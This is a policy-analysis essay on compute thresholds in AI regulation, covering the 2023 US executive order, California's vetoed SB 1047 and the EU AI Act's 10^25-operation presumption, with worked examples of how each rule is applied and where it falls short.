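The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, presumably because a small specialised model can still be dangerous. But this was less computing than frontier models used. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* put the cost of such a run at hundreds of thousands of dollars and had identified 81 models of all kinds above that level by April 2024, with another 86 that might be. At least one biological model already appeared to exceed the threshold, so the biological threshold could burden a developer from the start.

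The threshold for biological models was also easier to avoid. It applied to models trained "primarily" on biological data, and the order did not define that word, which left a standard inside the rule. If "primarily" means more than half, a developer could add an equal quantity of ordinary text to the training data and fall under the general threshold. Doubling the data roughly doubles the compute, which is prohibitively expensive at 10^26 operations but may be affordable at 10^23. Heim suggested covering any model trained *with* enough biological data, whatever else its developer added.

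That change would close the loophole but leave open whether 10^23 is the right threshold. Heim thought 10^23 might suit models that predict what a protein does, but that models that predict how a virus escapes the immune system might need a lower threshold. He also doubted that the usual form of red-teaming made sense for biological models, because checking a dangerous prediction in a laboratory could itself be dangerous. He expected more from conventional precautions, such as screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which the executive order also promoted. The Bureau of Industry and Security left biological models out of its main proposal and planned a separate survey for them.

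### What a wrong answer would have cost

In the cost model, a rule's benefits usually have to justify the research needed to write it. The placeholder needed little research, so a small benefit could justify it. Choosing a round number above the training compute of every known model takes far less work than finding the point at which models become dangerous, and the drafters had written the broad definition anyway.

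Each determination also took little effort. A rule was useful even though the bureau believed that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, because every other developer also needed to know whether it was covered. Nearly all of them could easily tell that they were far below 10^26. Under the broad definition, anyone with a general-purpose model of 30 billion parameters would have had to consider the model's potential use in weapons and cyberattacks before deciding that the order did not apply.

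Covering a model by mistake would have cost its developer relatively little. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, warned that a company above the American threshold would spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies likely to cross it. The bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents together. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. At $300 an hour, each company would spend about $100,000, or 0.1% of the $100 million or more that *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives as the cost of a 10^26 run in 2024. If only three companies shared the hours, the figure would be about 0.5%.

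The threshold triggered only a reporting duty, which weakens the best-known complaint about it. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10^26 turned out to be the size of model needed to cure cancer. The developer would have had to file reports but could have continued training, because the duty did not include a licence or a power to halt the work. The legal basis probably helps explain this limit. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government collect information from industry, and the bureau justified its proposal as a way to assess the industry's ability to support national defence.

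Besides taking staff time, reporting created a security risk, because the reports would describe unreleased models and the security around them. The bureau called this information extremely sensitive, and a leak could do more damage than years of paperwork. Adams and colleagues report that analysts also foresaw the risk of officials reusing the threshold for stricter rules, which later happened. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the US AI Diffusion Framework, a later set of export controls, used 10^26 to identify "controlled models". The threshold may be much too crude for deciding who can export a model, even if it is good enough for deciding who must file a report.

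The more serious error was that the threshold could miss dangerous models. Because it was set above all existing models, it burdened nobody at first but also produced no reports about any of them. The drafters were in effect assuming that the danger lay in the next generation. Heim, who generally objects to compute as the only test, objected to it less where the threshold is high and the burden low. The general threshold met both conditions, but meeting them does nothing about dangerous models below the threshold. The order's main protection against those models was its instruction to Commerce to update the threshold.

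### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce could show whether it would use that power well. The reporting system was still a proposal, and a further order in the Federal Register (2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Grok-3 came out the following month, so the general threshold may never have applied to a released model, although companies should have reported any runs above it that they were planning or conducting before the revocation. Outsiders cannot check this because the reports are confidential.

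The 10^26 threshold has outlasted the order. Biden's drafters meant an agency to replace it, but California, New York and Illinois have since put it into their own laws. The federal executive has returned to judging models by what they can do. An order of June 2026 calls for a classified benchmarking process that identifies "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

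## California's vetoed SB 1047: attempts to keep a number accurate

California legislators took up the 10^26 threshold a few months after Biden's order and spent much of 2024 arguing about how to keep it from going out of date. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February. The bill would have gone well beyond reporting, requiring the developer of a "covered model" to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Because these duties were heavier than those in the executive order, mistakes about which models were covered would have had more serious consequences.

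The version that the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes both conditions in full. The performance comparison would use common benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do.

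The year mattered because algorithms improve, so a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will probably be much better than one trained with the same number in 2024. By naming 2024, the drafters fixed a level of performance, so the law would still cover later models that reached that level with less compute.

In June, Wiener replaced the performance clause with a cost condition. Under the 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a model had to exceed 10^26 operations, and that much compute had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Transformer's *Wiener* reports the senator's explanation that he was "not looking to cover startups". The cost condition stayed in the final bill.

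### Either condition, or both

Legislators can correct under-inclusion in a coverage test by adding a condition with "or", which can only bring more models under the law, and over-inclusion by adding one with "and", which can only take models out.

Two hypothetical models from 2027 show the difference. A small company trains an efficient model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and better algorithms make it as capable as a 2024 model trained with 10^26. A group of universities trains a much larger model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but it is mediocre because the data is poor. In this scenario, 10^26 operations cost only $30 million by 2027.

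| | Efficient model | Large, cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Training cost | $6 million | $60 million |
| As good as a 10^26 model of 2024? | Yes | No |
| Threshold of 10^26 alone | Not covered | Covered |
| May version: compute or performance | Covered | Covered |
| Final version: compute and cost | Not covered | Not covered |

If performance is a good guide to danger, the law should cover the efficient model and exempt the large one. The plain threshold does the opposite. The May version fixes the first error by covering the efficient model, and the final version fixes the second by exempting the large one.

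Legislators could have corrected both mistakes by covering any model that either used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, or performed well enough. But this would still have covered the small company with a $6 million model, which Wiener wanted to rule out. The June amendment was therefore partly a choice about which mistake to accept.

### Predicting performance

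The performance clause added a standard alongside the rule, and this standard would have been hard to apply. Many of the bill's duties began before training, so a developer would have had to predict the scores of a model it had not yet trained and compare them with those of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. No publicly known model had yet used that much compute, so the developer would have had to predict those scores too.

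The clause also did not specify how to combine the benchmarks. A model might do better than the comparison model at programming but worse at translation, and two careful lawyers could disagree about whether its performance was "similar". Developers of very small models could be confident that the clause did not cover them, but a company planning a run of 4 × 10^25 operations with a promising new method could not. Under the numeric threshold alone, the company would only have needed to check the total number of operations.

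Critics also worried that the clause would cover smaller models over time, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The worry was reasonable. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, it improves by a factor of about 100 over five years. By 2029, a model trained with 10^24 operations could then match one trained with 10^26 in 2024. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, the smaller run would cost about $1 million, or less if chips became cheaper, an amount many university laboratories could afford.

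Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, had already argued in April, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that a fixed number also goes wrong, though less noticeably. If regulators keep raising the threshold to follow the largest models, smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities below it, but if they leave it alone, it eventually covers much of the industry. Ball also pointed out that compute differs from the measures of size in banking law. Banks generally want to grow, whereas AI companies already have an incentive to use less compute for the same result because it is an expense.

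Ball concluded that compute should not trigger any regulation, except perhaps reporting requirements. His argument can equally support the performance clause, which would have kept covering models at a given level of capability as that level became cheaper to reach. The clause's growing reach is not necessarily a fault. If a model can help someone build a weapon, the problem is worse if the model cost only $1 million. The growing reach would be a fault if the 2024 level of performance turned out to be harmless or if society learned to cope with it, and in mid-2024 nobody could know whether either would happen.

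### The exemption

Another part of the May version also offered a remedy for over-inclusion. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the duties if it could rule out dangerous capabilities with a reasonable margin for safety. One way was to show that the model would be no more capable than another model that plainly lacked dangerous capabilities. The universities' mediocre model could probably have qualified this way.

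Opponents objected that developers were supposed to claim the exemption before training a model. In a passage quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because developers had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until they had determined whether it qualified. The Chamber overstated the problem. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the exemption, explains that a developer who could not rule out danger beforehand could train the model under safeguards and test it afterwards.

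The Assembly committee nevertheless proposed removing the exemption, and legislators removed it over the summer. Besides its point about timing, the committee argued that the bill was based on the assumption that models above the threshold were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. This reasoning treats compute as the danger itself rather than a proxy for it. Without the exemption, a developer whose model exceeded both thresholds could no longer avoid the duties by showing that the model was harmless.

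### Resetting the number from 2027

The same committee wanted a way to change the threshold, and thought it might need to be either lowered or raised. With better data and designs, a 10^25 model might one day be able to cause a critical harm. Or 10^26 models might prove harmless, and testing them all would overwhelm the regulator once much larger models existed.

The bill's final text required California's Government Operations Agency to issue new compute figures by January 2027 and every year after, with the approval of a nine-member board. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into covered models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal law, and advice from industry, academics and others. If it missed the deadline, the original figures would stay in force.

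Only a new statute could change the $100 million cost condition, so the regulator had little power to bring more startups under the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) nevertheless complained in a letter to Wiener that an earlier draft gave the regulator "far too much unchecked discretion" and might cover more and more startups.

Under the final text, the effective threshold was the higher of the agency's number and the amount of compute that $100 million could buy. If the agency's number is 10^26 operations and that much compute costs $100 million, the two are equal. If the cost of 10^26 operations falls to $20 million, $100 million buys 5 × 10^26. Lowering the agency's number to 10^25 would then cover no additional models, because any model trained with less than 5 × 10^26 operations would still cost less than $100 million. Raising the number above 5 × 10^26 would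 exempt more models. Cheaper compute would therefore have left the agency able to narrow the law but not to widen it.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz (2024), a writer on AI who supported the bill, cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million on newer chips. At that price, the bill's $100 million cost minimum already put the real threshold at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Mowshowitz complained that the bill would now weaken over time, whereas it had previously been set to strengthen.

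Several of Mowshowitz's readers thought the change did less damage. They expected the leading companies to spend far more than $100 million on a model soon, and they argued that if dangerous capabilities appeared in the most expensive models first, the government would have time to respond before cheaper ones caught up. Mowshowitz also hoped that the change would matter little in practice. But the legislature would have had to make that response, and its slowness was a good part of the reason for giving the job to an agency.

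### Limits for fine-tuning

The bill also set a separate compute limit to determine who was responsible when a company further trained someone else's covered model. If the company used less compute than the limit, the original developer would remain responsible for the altered copy, but if it used more, the company would become the developer of a new covered model.

The June text set this limit at 25 per cent of the original model's training compute. The California Legislature's July text replaced that with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The two limits are nearly the same for an original model trained with 10^26 operations. For one trained with 10^27, the limit fell from 2.5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^25, so responsibility would have passed to the second company after much less compute.

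Neither figure had much to do with when fine-tuning makes a model dangerous. The Assembly committee noted that leaked figures suggested GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI advised that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples. That is roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the original amount. A developer would have been responsible for any amount of fine-tuning between that point and nearly a third of the original compute, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety over so wide a range.

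Andreessen Horowitz objected instead that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. In support, the firm counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but it misread the limit, which applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. The developers of those three (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B) had not made them by fine-tuning one. The objection was still fair, because cheaper compute would eventually have brought small companies over the limit.

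According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Wiener added a rule in August that a fine-tuned model would be covered only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million, a minimum no agency could change. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, the 3 × 10^25 operations the bill already required for fine-tuning cost $30 million, so the new minimum would have made no difference until compute prices fell by two thirds.

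The amendment also seems to have opened a gap. Drafters copied the $10 million condition into the definition of the altered copies for which the original developer remained responsible. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for $1 million as neither a new covered model nor the original developer's responsibility. This was probably a slip, but such slips become more likely as a rule gains conditions.

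### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a key question was whether to base regulation on a model's cost and computation or on "the system's actual risks". He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data, so a large model would face strict requirements even if it did only basic tasks.

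Both of Newsom's criticisms of the threshold as a proxy are sound. The complaint about small models was the stronger one, because no version of the bill dealt with them, and even the performance clause measured only general ability. But the executive order had already set a lower threshold for biological models, which is a simple way to reduce the problem. Newsom's objection is a good argument for adding an alternative condition under which a model would be covered, but a weaker one for giving up numeric thresholds.

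Newsom also wanted regulation to keep pace with the technology. His veto message did not mention the agency's power to reset the compute figures each year, or the cost condition that would have limited that power.

### Testing for actual risk

Newsom did not say how a test of actual risk would work, but his examples suggest it would be based on use. A hospital that uses a model to rank emergency patients would fall under the law, while a shop that uses the same model to answer questions about refunds would not. The developer may not know what its customers are doing, so the customers would have to apply the test themselves or a regulator would have to inspect them. They could do this only after someone had chosen a use, well after training.

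Such a test makes sense for medical errors or unfair lending, but much less for the harms in SB 1047, because a person planning a cyberattack will not register it as a high-risk use. Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* argues that anyone can quickly turn a sufficiently capable model to almost any purpose, and that a developer who has published the weights can do nothing to stop this.

The alternative is a test based on what a model can do. Specialists would try to get it to help with weapons or cyberattacks, including after fine-tuning and with its safeguards removed, and someone would have to decide how much help was too much. There are three obvious candidates for applying this test, and each has a problem:

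- Developers know their models best, but they would be deciding whether the law applied to them, and a finding of low risk would save them money.
- A state agency would be more independent, but it would need access to unreleased models and staff who are hard to hire on a government salary.
- A court would usually see the case after the harm had happened, and would be prone to hindsight bias.

If size is irrelevant, nobody can rule out even a small model without examining it, which is difficult because there are so many models. A capability test would also come too late for the duties that SB 1047 would have imposed before training.

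SB 1047 used compute and cost thresholds to determine which developers had to assess their models, and then applied a test of actual risk. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained. Newsom presented the thresholds and the risk test as alternatives, but the bill used both. His complaint about basic tasks was still partly valid, because the developer of a harmless model above both thresholds would have had to complete all the paperwork, and legislators had removed the exemption that might have applied.

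### Replies to the governor

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener said that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. These criticisms are less contradictory than they sound, because a rule can be over- and under-inclusive at once, as the rule that retired pilots at 60 was. Wiener's stronger point was that he would have welcomed the criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

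Wiener also rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped write it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited researchers in the field, supported it, and Hinton called its approach very sensible. Their support is good evidence that the danger was worth legislating about, but little evidence that 10^26 operations and $100 million were the right thresholds.

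Other defenders doubted that Newsom had given his real reasons. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought there were very good reasons to single out the most expensive models, including keeping barriers to entry low for startups, and did not believe that Newsom would have signed a broader bill. Mowshowitz noted that Newsom had warned about a chilling effect on small developers only weeks before objecting that the bill left small models out. Both suspected that lobbying had decided the matter, though neither could show it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has lighter duties and the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so it seems unlikely that he vetoed SB 1047 because of the number alone.

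## The EU AI Act: a number that creates a presumption

The EU's AI Act came into force in the summer of 2024, while California's legislators were removing the exemption for harmless large models from SB 1047. The Act contains a similar exemption. It presumes that its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also extend these duties to models trained with less compute.

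The Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider has duties such as publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack.

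Article 3 ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This is a loose standard because it doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced or which tasks matter. It could be read to include only the best model in the world and its equals, or the best twenty models.

The capability level that places a model among the most advanced also changes over time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject a fixed level, whereas SB 1047's performance clause would have fixed it at that of a 2024 model. Under the guidelines, a model can stop being one of the most advanced when better ones appear, even if it has not changed.

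Few companies could apply this definition with confidence, since they would have to compare their model with every leading rival. Most can avoid that comparison because the law also sets a numeric threshold. Under the second paragraph of *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

### A model above the line

Suppose a company in Lyon plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training will take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

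Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold or it learns the model will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before the main training run starts, so the Lyon company will have to notify the Commission before it has a model. The company must report the figure to two significant digits and explain how it was calculated.

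With its notification, the company may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. Because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, the obvious argument is that the model will be much weaker than the best models. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers could not make this argument before training. The Commission deals with this problem by accepting forecasts, so the Lyon company could submit benchmark scores predicted from how its smaller models improved with compute.

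The company must supply the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.8 × 10^25 has a better chance than one at 5 × 10^26. Promising to add safeguards will not help, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to fulfil the duties, not a reason for exemption.

The duties apply while the Commission considers the company's case, and end only if the Commission accepts it, on the day it tells the company so. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so even a company that expects to win may have to spend months testing the model and preparing to report incidents. If it wins and then improves the model substantially, it has to notify the Commission again.

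Article 52 allows a provider to submit these arguments with its notification, but does not expressly allow it to submit them later. A company whose model was among the best in 2026 but far behind by 2028 would therefore have no obvious occasion to make its argument, even though the moving definition would give it a good one.

### A model below the line

Suppose a company in Tallinn trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Because its training data is excellent, the model finds software flaws as well as the leading models do.

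Article 52, read literally, might require this company to notify too, because the duty applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute it used. The Commission reads it more narrowly. According to a footnote in its guidelines, only the compute threshold and a related test for modified models trigger notification until the Commission adds other criteria. The Tallinn company can therefore determine whether it must notify by counting operations. The Commission's reading gives providers more certainty, but it means that nobody has to report a small model that performs unexpectedly well.

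The Commission can still designate the model as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, lists the criteria the Commission must consider. They include the number of parameters, the data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its measured capabilities and its number of users.

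This is a list of factors of the kind Korobkin placed between rules and standards, and it contains a small rule. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that the law presumes a model has a wide reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach is only one of the factors, so passing 10,000 does not automatically lead to designation.

If the Commission designates the model, the duties begin when it informs the company. After six months, the company can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons.

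The Tallinn company could also cross the threshold after release. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so the company must keep a running total of training operations. Another 7 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.06 × 10^25, and the company would have to notify the Commission. The 2024 American proposal left unclear whether to add fine-tuning operations to those used in pre-training in this way.

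| | Lyon model, 1.8 × 10^25 | Tallinn model, 3.6 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The company, by notifying | The Commission, alone or after an alert |
| Who has to make the case | The company, to get out | The Commission, to bring the model in |
| When the duties start | When the model meets the condition, even during the argument | When the Commission informs the company |
| Way out | Arguments sent with the notification | Request for reassessment after six months |

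### Who pays for the argument

The Act uses a rule for ordinary cases and reserves the standard for disputed ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 models come up in a year, that checking a model's compute takes one hour, and that a full argument about its capabilities takes 40 hours. Applying the standard to every model would take 2,000 hours. If the compute check settles 45 cases and someone disputes the other five, the checks take 50 hours and the arguments take 200, for a total of 250.

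The saving depends on people disputing only the cases that the number misclassifies, and the burden of proof affects which cases they dispute. If the duties would cost the Lyon company 30, it will not spend 40 on an argument, even one it is sure to win, so a harmless model will stay under the law. The Commission faces a similar choice about the Tallinn model, but it is limited by staff rather than budget. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A short-staffed unit will probably leave some dangerous models alone because building a case against them takes too long.

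Above the threshold, the burden of proof at least falls on the provider, which knows more about the model than the Commission does. The Lyon company has its own test results and design documents, and would have little reason to volunteer them if the Commission had to prove the model dangerous. For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to start with less information than the provider. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to a model for testing, but it first needs some reason to look at that model.

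*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares the procedure to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which lets a large platform argue that it should not count as a "gatekeeper". Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can challenge its designation only in court. The article suggests that legislators may have included a right of rebuttal because they knew so little about these models' systemic risks. That lack of knowledge seems a good reason to make the presumption rebuttable, but it also makes rebuttals harder to judge.

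### Counting rules

The Act states the presumption in a single sentence, which refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" but does not list what counts toward the total. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 run to more than 30 pages, including an annex on how to count computation. They do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

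A provider can choose between two methods of estimation. One is the familiar formula of six operations per parameter per token. The other starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

For example, 10,000 chips running for 60 days at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in total.

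Deciding which operations to include is harder. A recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, mentions pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that a model produces. The Commission concluded that methods change too fast for it to list every relevant activity, so it gave examples and a general principle that providers should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

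| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the models whose weights the provider merges into the new one | Training a larger "parent" model that the new one learns from |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
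| | Research experiments that only teach the staff something |

These choices can decide whether the presumption applies. Suppose a company uses 8.5 × 10^24 operations for pre-training. The company also has a 100-billion-parameter model generate 10 trillion tokens of private training text, and keeps the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10^24 operations. The Commission would count all of them, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If only the operations for the kept text counted, the total would be 8.7 × 10^24, just below it.

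The company might also fall below the threshold by publishing the synthetic text. The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the count because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other internet data. This makes sense for a company that downloads such data, but the exclusion does not distinguish downloading the data from producing it.

The rules for distilled models leave a larger loophole. Developers often distil a large model by training a small one to imitate it, and the small model can acquire much of the large one's ability. A company that distils a rival's model must count the compute that produced any private training text, but not the compute the rival spent on the large model. Providers gain less by distilling their own models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a smaller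 variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one it came from did.

A provider only has to estimate its training compute to within 30 per cent, in its own best judgement. One that estimates 8 × 10^24 may have used 1.04 × 10^25, and one that estimates 1.4 × 10^25 may have used 9.8 × 10^24. An honest estimate between roughly 8 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 therefore cannot show whether a model is above the threshold. A tolerance this wide is probably unavoidable when companies estimate before training, but it removes some of the precision that makes a numeric threshold attractive.

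The Act's definition of an operation, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, includes any "mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, this would include storing a number, although neither of the Commission's methods includes such steps. Unlike the American measures, the definition doesn't mention integer operations, so a company that trained with integer arithmetic could try to argue that its total was close to zero.

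These questions arose because the activities called "training" keep changing. A speed limit does not have this problem, because new ways of driving do not make it unclear what a mile is. The Commission has specified much of what the term covers in advance, so providers know more than they would from the Act alone. For methods the Commission did not foresee, they have to apply the general principle about contributing to capabilities, which is a standard.

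### Two more numbers

The guidelines also introduce compute thresholds for questions that the Act had left to standards. One threshold is for deciding which models are general-purpose. The Act's definition requires "significant generality", and far more companies have to apply that definition than will ever train a model with 10^25 operations. The Commission wanted a simple test, so it chose 10^23 training operations combined with the ability to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video.

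The Commission started from another recital, which gives a billion parameters as a sign of generality. Training a model of that size on about 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations. The Commission checked this figure against eight widely used models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. The largest of the eight used the least compute because its developer trained it on much less text.

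Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the consultation draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22. The Commission raised it tenfold because it had removed several smaller models from its examples. Universities and non-profit groups had trained those models purely for research, and the Commission decided that they were not typical of what the Act should cover.

This number is only an indicator. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations passes the test because it generates text, but it falls outside the definition if transcription is all it does well. A music generator can also pass, because song lyrics count as speech, and still fall outside the definition if it does only music well. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

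The other new threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. The company normally becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25. If the original has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

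When a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the limit for Llama 3.1 405B. A developer that keeps its training compute secret may therefore leave its customers with a stricter limit.

The Commission chose a proportion, whereas California's drafters ended up with a fixed number. It reasoned that training on the same data takes more operations for a larger model, so a fixed limit would allow less modification of large models than of small ones. It conceded that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute. The objection that California's Assembly committee raised about fine-tuning also applies to the proportion, because a company could remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute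 and stay far below the limit.

### Where 10^25 came from

Compute thresholds entered the EU negotiations late. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators for the Parliament, the member states and the Commission discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26, a hundred-thousand-fold range. A prominent paper of July 2023 had offered 10^26 as an example of a simple approach. The negotiators settled on 10^25 in their deal that December.

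At a press briefing after the deal, the Commission described the number as an initial threshold meant to capture the current generation of frontier models, according to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. Unlike Biden's threshold, the European one was low enough to cover at least one model already on the market.

Some critics thought the threshold was still too high. In a statement written the day after the deal, the law professor Hacker (2023) estimated that only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. Google (2023) had told negotiators that thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers were unsuitable. It wanted the law to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, with a code of practice for the most advanced models. Google had an obvious interest in this as a developer of such models, but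 Newsom made much the same argument against SB 1047 a year later.

### Whether to move the line

The complaint that the threshold is too low came later and has become the more common one. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, a threshold equal to the largest training run at the end of 2023 would be about a hundredth of the largest run three years later. The Act's category is supposed to contain the most advanced models, but the threshold increasingly covers models that are not among them, so the presumption is becoming less accurate.

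The Commission can change the number without a new statute. Under Article 51, it must amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to "reflect the state of the art". Parliament and the member states can block a delegated act but do not have to negotiate it line by line. In terms of the earlier cost example, the EU can update its rule with little effort.

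By 27 July 2026 the Commission had not used its power to change the threshold, and the consolidated text of the Act still contained 10^25. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 it had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026 but left Article 51 as it was.

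One reply to the critics is that providers of weaker models can rebut the presumption. Rebuttal works for a few models but poorly for dozens, since each provider has to prepare a case and the Commission has to judge it. Once enough models are in this position, a single delegated act takes less work than handling each case separately.

A better defence of the current number is that a model does not become safe when newer models overtake it. A model that could help someone attack a power grid in 2025 can still do so in 2028, even if ten others are better at it by then. Algorithms have also improved, so 10^25 operations now produce a more capable model than they did in 2023. On this view, the number should stay the same or even fall, and the flaw is in a definition that compares models with one another. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* partly reconciles the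 two views by suggesting that coverage may change as society adapts to more capable models, and that the Commission could add thresholds as well as move the existing one.

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would also reverse the burden of proof for models between the two. Providers would no longer have to show that these models were harmless, and the Commission would have to designate the dangerous ones individually. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of these models are dangerous and whether 36 people could find them.

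Other critics still think the threshold misses too many models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* predicted that it would become less useful as smaller models with better data outperformed larger ones. The Act addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII already include several of the alternatives to compute that *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists, such as benchmarks and numbers of users. These criteria suit models like the Tallinn company's, but they only have an effect if the Commission applies them.

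### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has been able to rule on rebuttals and designate models since 2 August 2025, and to impose fines since 2 August 2026. As of early December 2026, no notification, rebuttal or designation appears to be public. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the list does not appear to be public either.

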